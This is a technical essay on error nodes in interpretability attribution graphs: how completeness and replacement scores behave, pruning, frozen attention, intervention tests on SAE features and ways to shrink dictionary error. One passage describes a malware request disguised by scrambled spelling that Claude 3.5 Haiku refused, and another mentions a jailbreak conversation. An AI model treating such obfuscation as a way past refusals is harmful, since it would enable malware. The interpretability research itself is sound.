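Consider a graph with one output, an early feature F1 and a later feature F2. After rescaling, the inputs are:

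| Target | From F2 | From F1 | From the embedding | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The influence of F2 on the output is 0.5. F1 has a direct edge of 0.3 and a path through F2 that contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so its influence is 0.6. The embedding acts only through F1, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The three errors have a combined influence of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

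The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from embeddings through paths of features, rather than from error nodes. Here embeddings contribute 0.54 and error nodes 0.46, so the score is 0.54.

The completeness score looks at one edge at a time. For each node that has inputs, it takes the share of those inputs that does not come from errors, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. In the example, the shares are 0.8 for the output, 0.6 for F2 and 0.9 for F1, so the completeness score is

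(1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.6) = 1.64/2.1 ≈ 0.78

A random walk makes the difference between the scores easier to see. Start at the output and step backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its rescaled value, until you reach an embedding or an error. The replacement score is the probability of ending at an embedding. The completeness score is the share of all steps, over many walks, that do not land on an error. If N is the average number of steps in a walk, then

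1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / N

In the example, N is 2.1 and 0.46/2.1 is about 0.22, which agrees with the completeness score of 0.78. Completeness is never lower than replacement, because every walk has at least one step. A graph with long chains can have a high completeness score even if most of its chains end in error.

Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. Suppose two features contribute +50 and −50 to a target and an error contributes 1. The target's net input is 1, which equals the error's contribution, but the error's share of the absolute input is only 1/101. Conversely, two large errors can cancel each other and still count as a lot of influence. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the features determined the net input of any particular node.

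### Scores in real graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku had a higher error, about 21.7%, despite having more features and averaging 235 active per token.

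The error's share of influence can be much larger than these percentages suggest. For the 18-layer model and the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", they compare a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders, each of which predicts only its own layer's MLP output:

| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
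| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for a single prompt, but switching to a CLT also gave the largest improvement in average scores on ordinary text. Adding features helped too, with diminishing returns.

On the telephone prompt, the two graphs differ far more in replacement than in completeness. By the formula above, the scores imply about 2 steps per walk in the CLT graph (0.39/0.20) and about 2.9 in the other (0.63/0.22). The chance of hitting an error at each step is nearly the same, at 20% and 22%, so replacement differs mainly because longer walks have more steps at which to hit one.

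A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the chains of features in a graph because one feature can write to many later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with per-layer transcoders has a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, each amplifying the next. The CLT graph replaces them with features at layer 1. The average path from an embedding to the output is 2.3 edges long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If the dictionary lacks one feature in a chain, the researcher can't follow the chain past that point, and this is less likely in a shorter chain because it has fewer features that could be missing.

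But the model may not use the shorter chain. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through later layers. None of this appears in the CLT graph. If the original model works this way, the CLT's replacement score is higher partly because the CLT leaves out real steps. The score compares the influence of features with that of error nodes, and does not test whether the connections between features match those in the model.

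Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better replacement score either. In the multi-laboratory replication that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, researchers added linear skip connections to per-layer transcoders for GPT-2. This lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not raise the replacement score. A skip connection can carry an earlier layer's error forward and so help predict the next MLP output. The reconstruction measure counts all of that improvement, whereas the replacement score counts only the part that began in earlier features. Fine-tuning transcoders to match the model's predictions gave a similar result. The KL divergence between the original and the replacement model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

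### Pruned graphs

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune it by keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an invented acronym, they report:

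| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

In the small graph above, pruning F2 would turn its 0.5 input to the output into error. The only path left from the embedding would run through F1, so the replacement score would fall from 0.54 to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Completeness would fall from 0.78 to 0.57/1.3, or about 0.44.

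Like an error, a pruned feature can be a missing common cause, but a researcher can restore the feature and read its label. This is a reason to train dictionaries with more active features than the final graph needs. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for GPT-2, graphs of a given final size scored best when the transcoder had about 5 to 10 times as many active features as remained after pruning.

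The simplified diagrams that accompany many findings leave out still more. Their boxes are supernodes, which are similar features that a researcher has grouped by hand. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem". Neuronpedia does score them, and gives its scores the same two names. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's scores for a simplified graph count only influence through the grouped features. A completeness score of 0.5 could therefore mean that half of the weighted input comes from errors, or that the researcher left half of it out of the diagram.

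### An obfuscated request

The worst case in Ameisen and colleagues' paper is a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, an office macro that searches for passwords. Scrambled spelling and erratic capital letters disguise the request. The model refuses, and the graph contains refusal-related features at the tokens where its answer begins. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back any further.

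Several explanations fit this graph. For example, the model might have decoded the words and recognised the request, or it might have reacted to the strange spelling. In the first case, it should still answer a harmless request scrambled in the same way, but in the second it might refuse. We can't tell from the graph which happened, because the information passes through error nodes.

The researchers weren't surprised, since the prompt is very unlike ordinary text and a CLT probably predicts the model's activity poorly on it. This fits Dorrell's finding that an SAE's error contained more structure on text unlike its training data. A good average score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a CLT will do well on an unusual prompt, and people often want an explanation because a prompt or response was unusual.

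### Causes that act through attention

Attribution graphs omit some causes that error nodes do not capture either. An attention head computes how much to attend to each token position and moves information from those positions. The graph includes the information moved but treats the attention pattern as constant, so it omits what caused that pattern.

Suppose a feature f has an activation of 2, and a head carries it to a later token with an attention weight of 0.5. The target multiplies what arrives by a weight of 3, so the edge from f is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Suppose also that the attention weight would have been 0.1 if another feature, g, had been inactive. The edge would then have been 0.6, so g is responsible for 2.4 of the target's input, but the attribution graph attributes the full 3 to f. If the same head writes to several later features, g is a common cause of all of them, and the graph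 has no arrows from g to represent this effect.

The two scores don't measure this. A CLT that reproduced every MLP perfectly would have no error nodes and a replacement score of 1, yet g would still get no credit. Frozen normalisation leaves out a similar effect. A feature that increases the norm of the residual stream also increases the normalisation denominator, which reduces the contributions of all other features at that position.

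Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless. One mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt", and Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word instead of another.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to answer such questions. Before a head turns its attention scores into weights, the score between two positions is a product:

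score = (x_q)ᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the query position (the one attending), x_k is the residual stream at the key position (the one that might be attended to), and W is a fixed matrix for the head. Writing each x as a sum of features, a bias and an error, and multiplying out, gives one term for every pair of components. A large term between two features means that their combination increased the head's attention to the key position.

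In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the key-side features for aunt and uncle names, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names instead. In another example, a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, features for a correct answer drew attention to the right option, and moving those features to another option could change the model's choice.

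Errors matter here too, and in pairs. If the features supply 80% of the relevant signal on each side of the product and the errors supply 20%, pairs of features account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. The other 36% involves an error on at least one side. (These percentages are invented and assume that all the contributions are positive.)

Kamath and colleagues also had to record which attention heads carried each edge. This is hard in a transcoder graph because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They considered three ways to limit every edge to a single layer of attention. Two of them, a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers and SAEs on attention outputs, let errors build up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions. They chose the third, an SAE on the residual stream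 at every layer. But edges between SAE features pass through the original MLPs, so they are no longer linear and may describe only a narrow neighbourhood of the prompt.

The extension therefore recovers some of the causes behind attention, but its MLP edges are no longer exact. It also explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights. A head's weights add up to 1, so it may attend to one token partly because the others scored poorly, and the method has no automatic way to pick out the important cases. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens when the researchers wanted to know how the model had computed the "correct answer" features.

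### Error nodes in open tools and later papers

The most widely used open implementation is the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It outputs a matrix of direct effects between embeddings, features, errors and outputs, in which error nodes again have no parents. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. Users seem to encounter this problem often. Lindsey and colleagues' overview of the replications names error nodes that are "simply too prevalent" as one of the method's main limitations.

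The library also limits how many features it traces. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, the main Python package index, is a fork of the library with a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues similarly trace back only from the most influential features, and treat the others as errors while choosing which to trace next. Like an error, an untraced feature affects other nodes but has no recorded causes, though its causes can be found by running more backward passes.

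*DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to an image-generating diffusion model. Its graphs have separate "truncation-error" nodes, presumably for contributions that the tracing procedure cut off. It also merges the error nodes from all positions into one node per layer for each of the model's two streams, image and text. This makes the graphs much smaller, but it can make unrelated errors look like a common cause. If an error at one position affects feature X and an unrelated error at another position affects feature Y, the merged node has edges to both.

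Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, also reduce the number of nodes, but by training SAEs on the average activation over each turn of a conversation, so a graph has one set of features per turn instead of one per token. For a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing to producing repetitive nonsense, the pruned graph had about 1,300 nodes and linked the nonsense to features for jailbreak attempts and nuclear weapons. They use completeness and replacement scores to measure how much of the computation such graphs capture.

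However, the averages leave out a great deal. The turn-averaged SAE has a normalised error of 0.097 on average activations but 1.799 on individual tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A turn-level graph may describe a conversation's general course well, but its features probably miss anything that depends on particular words.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses error nodes without trying to interpret them. It trains a classifier to detect faulty reasoning steps from properties of their attribution graphs, including the total and average influence of the error nodes. If the model's computation is unusual when it makes a mistake, a large reconstruction error might be a useful warning.

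Some newer tools are designed to cover attention as well. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a system from the research group OpenMOSS that traces attention scores and uses Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. Such a replacement represents more of the model's computation as features, but it can add reconstruction errors.

A missing feature can also affect conclusions about what a model does not represent. Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. In one task, the model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" because the next word will be "1". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned number more often when the number was small, especially when it was 1. They could not tell whether the models represent small numbers in a special way, or whether they represent larger numbers just as well and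 the transcoders lacked features for them. In the second case, the plan would be in the error nodes.

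## Testing edges by intervention when the error also changes

An attribution graph describes a copy of the model in which reconstruction errors never change. To test one of its edges, a researcher changes the source feature in the real model and checks whether the target responds as the graph predicts. The errors at later layers may also change, and the test measures a different causal effect depending on whether the researcher allows this or holds them fixed.

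### Three ways to treat the error

At the edited layer, the researcher should normally keep the error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the edit as

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

The edit changes the activation vector from h to h + D(z′ − z), where z and z′ are the lists of feature activations before and after the edit, and the columns of D are the features' directions. This adds only the decoded change, so the reconstruction error stays the same. If z′ = z, the activation vector doesn't change.

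At later layers the edit has consequences of its own, and some of them fall outside the dictionary. There are three common ways to treat the error there:

| Error at the later layer | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Frozen at its original value while the features take new values | The part of the effect that passes through the named features |
| Free to change, because the model recomputes everything and the dictionary re-encodes the result | The total effect, through features and error together |
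| Dropped, so that only the decoded features go on to the next layer | The effect in a model that has lost its error, mixed with the damage from losing it |

In the earlier example of the error as a mediator, freezing it gave an effect of 2 and recomputing everything gave 3.5.

Dropping the error is the hardest of the three to interpret. A null edit measures the damage from dropping it, but subtracting that damage does not always give the feature's correct effect. Suppose a later feature computes max(0, 2f + 3e − 4), and f and e are both 1, so its activation is 1. Setting f to 0 while keeping the error lowers the activation to 0. If the researcher drops the error, the activation is 0 both before and after the edit, so f seems to have no effect.

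Whether to freeze the errors or recompute them depends on the claim being tested. An edge in an attribution graph is a direct effect with the errors frozen, so a test with frozen errors measures the same kind of effect. But such a test shares the graph's main assumption and can't reveal an important path that runs through the error. To detect that path, the researcher has to let the model recompute the errors.

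### Features that cross a cutoff

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how much the choice matters in small Pythia models. Each experiment used residual-stream SAEs at two consecutive layers. Li scaled one active feature at the earlier layer, let the model compute the next layer's activation, and re-encoded it with the later SAE. The measured changes in the later features are therefore total effects.

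Most were TopK SAEs, in which only the k features with the highest encoder scores are active. A feature just below the cutoff has zero activation, so a small change in the scores can make activations jump.

Suppose an activation vector has three coordinates, and the SAE has one feature for each but keeps only the two largest. Setting a feature at the previous layer to zero moves the vector slightly:

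| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (5, 3, 2.9) | (4.9, 2.8, 2.9) |
| Decoded features | (5, 3, 0) | (4.9, 0, 2.9) |
| Reconstruction error | (0, 0, 2.9) | (0, 2.8, 0) |

The third feature replaced the second in the selection. The vector moved a distance of only 0.22, but the decoded features moved by 4.17.

An attribution graph normally keeps the original selection, so here it would predict (4.9, 2.8, 0) for the features. This misses the true change by 4.03, or 97% of the change's length. Li scores predictions by this ratio, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li proposes a "margin graph" to improve on the usual graph. It adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those below the cutoff, and then selects the top k again.

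The table gives the results of setting one feature to zero. The prediction errors are medians, and FVU is for the earlier and later SAE in each pair.

| SAE pair | FVU | Selection changes | Prediction error, original selection | Prediction error, new selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 12.5%, 14.8% | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 11.0%, 16.5% | 74% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
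| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 14.8%, 10.3% | 89% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 7.1%, 6.3% | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 12.6%, 16.4% | 88% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| The same model and layers, ReLU SAEs | 17.4%, 21.7% | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Li's own TopK SAEs, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 10.9%, 15.5% | 92% | 0.842 | 0.050 |

When the selection changed in the five public TopK pairs, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in feature activations. Smaller edits changed the selection less often. Scaling a feature by 0.9 changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases, and both kinds of prediction were then accurate to within about 2%.

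Selecting features again accounts for most of the improvement. As a control, Li kept the predicted scores for all features but compared them with the old cutoff. The control's prediction error, pooled over three edit strengths on the first pair in the table, was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. The margin graph would be exact if the next layer responded linearly to the edit, so its remaining error comes from the layer's nonlinear response. Removing many features together increases this error. When all 16 active features of the first pair were set to zero, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the usual graph's 0.631.

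Approximation has little benefit when there are only a few edits. On an A100 graphics processor, recomputing the next layer for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds, while building and using the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. Li recommends recomputation to anyone who needs only the new activations.

### Better features, worse outputs

In the three-coordinate example, the decoded features moved by 4.17 while the activation vector moved by 0.22. The reconstruction error makes up the difference, so it changed from (0, 0, 2.9) to (0, 2.8, 0). Content that the dictionary had left out moved into the features, and other content moved into the error.

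The real SAEs showed a similar but weaker effect. When the selection changed, the decoded change from the entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the model's own change in activation. Most of it pointed in other directions, so it supplied only 21 to 29% of the model's change when measured along the direction of that change. The change in reconstruction error cancelled the excess and, together with the features that stayed selected, supplied the rest.

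Li then tested whether better predictions of the features also give better predictions of the model's output. The task was subject–verb agreement on prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", where a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. For each edit to a layer-3 feature, Li wrote the predicted feature activations into layer 4 of Pythia-70M, kept the old reconstruction error, and ran the rest of the model. The score was how far the resulting change in the preference for the correct verb differed from the change the edit really causes. After discarding edits with almost no effect, Li had 4,893 left:

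| Feature activations written into layer 4 | Mean error in the verb preference |
|---|---|
| Predicted with the original selection | 0.146 |
| The same, plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| Unchanged | 0.237 |
| Exact | 0.269 |
| Predicted with a new selection | 0.285 |

The margin graph predicted the features far better but the output nearly twice as badly. Even output predictions from the exact feature activations were worse than assuming the edit had no effect.

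The three-coordinate example shows why. Adding the old error to the exact features gives (4.9, 0, 2.9) + (0, 0, 2.9) = (4.9, 0, 5.8), which counts the third coordinate twice and loses the second. Adding it to the usual graph's prediction gives (4.9, 2.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2.9) = (4.9, 2.8, 2.9), which is correct because the prediction leaves the third coordinate in the error and the old error still contains it.

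This is strong evidence that the layer-4 error acts as a mediator. In a check on separate prompts, Li patched in both the exact features and the new error, which reproduced the edit's effect to within rounding. The miss of 0.269 with exact features therefore comes entirely from leaving out the change in error. The total effect of an edit averaged only 0.237 in absolute size, so the part that passed through the error was larger on average than the total. The effects through the features and through the error must therefore sometimes have opposite signs.

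Some of this mediation comes only from how the SAE divides the activation between features and error. Suppose the output in the example depends only on the second coordinate. The total effect is −0.2, but it splits into −3 through the features and +2.8 through the error because the SAE stopped representing the second coordinate as a feature. A researcher who froze the error would report an effect of −3, fifteen times the total effect.

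The features a dictionary uses also vary between training runs. Li trained SAEs from different random starts and rewrote one SAE's graph in terms of another's features. The rewritten graph reproduced 85% of the original's squared size when it could use all of the second SAE's features, but 47% when limited to those the second SAE had selected. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, compared with 11% for a random tenth. On a given token, one dictionary therefore leaves in its error much of what another treats as features, because the relevant features fall just below its cutoff.

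### Following an effect through two layers

A path in a circuit graph often runs through several features in turn. To test such paths, Li predicted how an edit at layer 3 of Pythia-70M changes the features at layer 5, using different descriptions of what happened at layer 4:

| Change passed on from layer 4 | Prediction error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Decoded features, predicted with the original selection | 0.884 |
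| Decoded features, predicted with a new selection | 0.999 |
| Decoded features, exact | 0.996 |
| Whole activation vector, predicted | 0.053 |
| Whole activation vector, exact | 0.029 |

Predicting layer 5 from the exact change in every layer-4 feature was no more accurate than assuming that layer 5 would stay the same. If layer 3 affected layer 5 only through those features, their exact new values would have been enough. The decoded change omits the change in the layer-4 reconstruction error, and including it by using the whole activation vector nearly eliminates the prediction error.

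How much this matters depends on how researchers build the graph. Marks and colleagues let gradients flow through the errors at later layers, so their estimates keep the influence that Li's decoded chains lose. In a graph made with cross-layer transcoders, a feature contributes directly to later features through the residual stream, and the errors cover only the MLP outputs. Li's result is a greater concern for graphs that use a residual-stream SAE at every layer and add up paths from feature to feature, as Kamath and colleagues' extension to attention might require.

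Li's models are very small, with 70 and 160 million parameters, and the output test used one SAE pair and one task. Li dropped a second task, continuing a repeated sequence of random words, because Pythia-70M succeeded on only 44% of the trial prompts. Each edit in the output test changed a single feature at the last token. A larger model might respond differently, especially if its dictionary has fewer features close to the cutoff.

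The ReLU pair is a useful contrast. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, so a feature's activation starts from zero when it enters and does not jump. Features still crossed zero in 69% of cases, but they made up only 5% of the squared change, and the usual graph's prediction error was just 0.075. The jumps are therefore mainly a product of TopK selection. (The ReLU SAEs also had a different training budget and context length, so the selection rule is not the only difference.)

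The error still mediated much of the effect in the ReLU pair. Measured along the direction of the model's own change, the decoded features typically supplied only 38% of that change, and the change in error supplied the other 62%. The later SAE's FVU was about 22%, so judging the error's importance by FVU would have badly underestimated its role in these interventions. Li did not run the output test on this pair or test any JumpReLU dictionaries. JumpReLU activations also jump, but one feature can become active without pushing another out, because each has its own threshold.

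### Perturbing cross-layer transcoder graphs

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with some errors frozen and others recomputed, using a method they call constrained patching. Because a cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, they choose a range of layers, change what the feature writes there, and otherwise hold the MLP outputs in the range at their original values. The real MLPs recompute only after the range ends, so the edit can change only the errors in later layers.

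The size of the effect therefore depends on where the range ends. Ameisen and colleagues give an 18-layer model a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the model completes it with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Analytics" appear to act mainly through later features for saying parts of the acronym, from layer 13 onward. If the range covers those later features, they can't respond, and changing the "Analytics" features should have less effect on the output. Comparing ranges can thus locate a mediator. But Ameisen and colleagues usually report the range with the largest effect, which makes agreement with the graph easier to find.

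The perturbation tests also hold attention patterns at their original values, as the graph does. Their results can therefore match the graph even if most of the feature's real effect comes from changing where the model attends.

To test edges and longer paths more systematically, they calculated the influence of one feature on another in the graph and compared it with the relative effect of ablating the earlier feature. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph tend to have larger effects when ablated. This is weak evidence that the predicted sizes are right, because Spearman correlation only compares rankings. If three true effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 10, 20 and 300, the correlation is 1.

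A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the original model and to the local replacement model, the copy with frozen errors. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the change in the copy probably has about the right size and differs mostly in direction.

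The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction gets worse gradually, but the size can become extremely inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the normalisation denominators are frozen, so they stay the same in the copy even when an edit makes the activations much larger. Frozen reconstruction errors presumably contribute too, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

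With larger dictionaries, the copy's response to an edit was slightly less faithful in direction and its errors in size were worse, even though larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Improving reconstruction on ordinary text is evidently not enough to make the copy respond to an edit as the original would.

The case studies look more successful because they require less precision. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of similar features and checked whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made it answer 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. Both experiments support the claim that these features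 help determine the last digit, but the simple explanation of how they do so predicted only one of the answers.

### Editing an image generator

*DifFRACT*, which builds attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], holds the recorded errors fixed in its graphs but not in its tests. In the tests, the transcoder replaces the MLP that contains the edited feature, while the rest of the model runs normally. The edited layer loses its reconstruction error, and later layers can respond. The right baseline would be an image made with the transcoder in place but no feature changed, because it would already include the damage from losing that error.

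The tests are scored on the finished image, which also reflects the effects of 41 later blocks that the graphs do not cover. Success therefore supports the practical value of the graph more than the accuracy of any one edge. In ten of the experiments, annotators compared images before and after an edit without knowing which edit had produced them. One experiment tested edits meant to overcome a colour prior, the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. With the same number of features changed, features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target. The advantage over co-activated features is encouraging because a missing common cause can produce co-activation.

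The team found these examples through an exploratory search of roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. This protects against keeping only the successes, though the chosen graphs may still be clearer than most.

### A successful edit with the wrong explanation

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even when the proposed mechanism is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model has the activation (2, 0, 1) on prompt A and (0, 0, 0) on prompt B. It outputs the sum of the second and third coordinates, which is 1 on A and 0 on B. Only the third coordinate causes this difference. The first also differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and the second can affect the output but is zero on both prompts.

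Suppose a researcher proposes that a feature with direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 controls the output. Patching the feature's value from A into B adds (v·(2, 0, 1))v = √2v. The result is (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, as on prompt A. The patch leaves the third coordinate unchanged but turns part of the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, creating a route that the model does not use on either prompt.

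The problem is worse if this feature is the only one in the dictionary. On prompt A, the reconstruction is then (1, 1, 0) and the reconstruction error is (1, −1, 1). The feature contributes 1 to the output and the error contributes −1 + 1 = 0, so an attribution graph would attribute the whole output to the feature. Ablating the feature while keeping the error would seem to confirm this, because the activation would become (1, −1, 1) and the output would fall to 0. But the output is actually caused by the third coordinate, which is entirely in the error.

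Keeping the error makes the edit clean, but the edited activation may still be one that could not occur naturally. Here the second coordinate is always 0 on real prompts, while the patch sets it to 1 and the ablation sets it to −1. A researcher could notice this by comparing edited activations with those from ordinary prompts. Testing the coordinates separately would also expose the mistake. Copying the first or the second coordinate from A into B leaves the output at 0, while copying the third changes it to 1. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions to separate. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest other controls, including replacement values that occur naturally, edits of the same size in random directions, and checks for effects that the claimed mechanism should not have.

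## Shrinking the error or choosing variables that leave none

Most of the difficulties so far come from what the dictionary leaves out. Researchers can train dictionaries that leave out less, or they can build graphs from variables that add up exactly to the model's activations. They usually judge a new dictionary by its FVU, so it is often unclear whether an improvement also reduced the share of the model's computation that passes through the error.

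### Better dictionaries

The simplest change is to add features, and some evidence suggests that this reduces the error's causal share. Wider dictionaries raised Ameisen and colleagues' replacement scores, and error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in Marks and colleagues' circuits when the SAEs were better. The extra compute is moderate. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a transcoder for every layer of a model with 7.6 billion parameters takes 9.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations with 8,000 features per layer, and 2.1 × 10¹⁹ with 32,000. Four times as many features require only 2.2 times as many operations, because running the model takes a large, fixed number of them.

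More features don't necessarily make circuits smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features in Gemma-2 2B and found that width made little difference to the number of nodes a circuit needed. The circuits could include error nodes, so we can't tell whether the extra features took over any of the error's influence.

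Another option is to let more features be active on each token. In GPT-4, doubling the number from 64 to 128 barely lowered the part of the error that seems to persist at any width. Hu and colleagues saw a larger benefit in transcoder adapters, which are dictionaries that model only how fine-tuning changed a model's MLPs. With an average of 0.1 active features per token, the top prediction differed from the fine-tuned model's on 13.6% of tokens. With 10 active features, it differed on 9.2%. When the MLPs were trained directly, with no sparsity limit, it still differed on 8.5%, so the denser adapter removed most of the avoidable disagreement, but it had a hundred times as many active features to interpret. These figures describe the whole model's output. Nobody seems to have measured how changing only the number of active features affects the influence of error nodes.

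Researchers can also train the dictionary to preserve both the model's activations and its predictions. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and a later feature computes 0.1 times the first plus 3 times the second. If the dictionary has room for only one coordinate, minimising reconstruction loss keeps the first. The FVU is then 0.1, but the error accounts for 99% of the later feature's variance. Minimising a loss based on the later feature would keep the second coordinate instead, which raises the FVU to 0.9 but lowers the error's share to 1%.

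Hu and colleagues use a loss of this kind, called a bridging loss. It feeds activations from the fine-tuned model through the remaining layers of the model with adapters, and vice versa, and penalises any change in the predictions. When they left this loss out, the adapters still reconstructed the activations accurately, but putting adapter layers into the fine-tuned model changed its predictions more. The predictions changed most when adapters replaced the last several layers. Two dictionaries with similarly small errors can therefore differ in how much those errors affect the model's predictions. Together with a loss on the final output, the bridging loss roughly triples the compute needed for training.

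However, better predictions don't guarantee that less influence passes through error nodes. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's predictions, the predictions improved but the replacement score fell slightly. An output loss rewards anything that corrects the final prediction, which could include features at one layer compensating for errors at another. Hu and colleagues checked for such compensation and found that replacing only some of the layers always did less damage than replacing all of them, which suggests that each adapter layer was approximating its own part of the model.

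Finally, a researcher can train a second dictionary on the first one's error. Engels and colleagues trained two SAEs this way, which together would still leave somewhat more than half of the original error. The SAEs would also add active features, so the fair comparison is with a single dictionary that has the same total number of active features. Engels and colleagues didn't put the new features into a circuit graph, and the effect on the causal share is unknown.

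### Neurons as nodes

Some variables leave no error to reduce. An MLP first computes a long list of hidden values, one for each of its neurons. (The earlier comparisons with "neurons" used coordinates of the vectors that pass between a model's components. Here a neuron is a hidden unit inside an MLP.) As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The MLP's output, apart from any constant bias, is therefore

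MLP(x) = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where a is a neuron's activation and d is the vector it writes. This looks like a dictionary's equation without ε. The dictionary's equation needs ε because its features were fitted to the activations, whereas this equation is how the MLP calculates its output in the first place. An attribution graph with a node for every neuron would need no MLP error nodes, though it would still treat attention patterns as constants.

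Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because circuits built from them seemed far too large, as in Marks and colleagues' tests. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output when they should have used its hidden neurons. Suppose one hidden neuron is active and writes the vector (1, −2, 1, 3) to the output. A graph of hidden neurons needs one node for this, but a graph of output coordinates needs four. The MLP's nonlinear function acts separately on each hidden neuron but not on each output coordinate, so a concept has little reason to line up with a single output coordinate.

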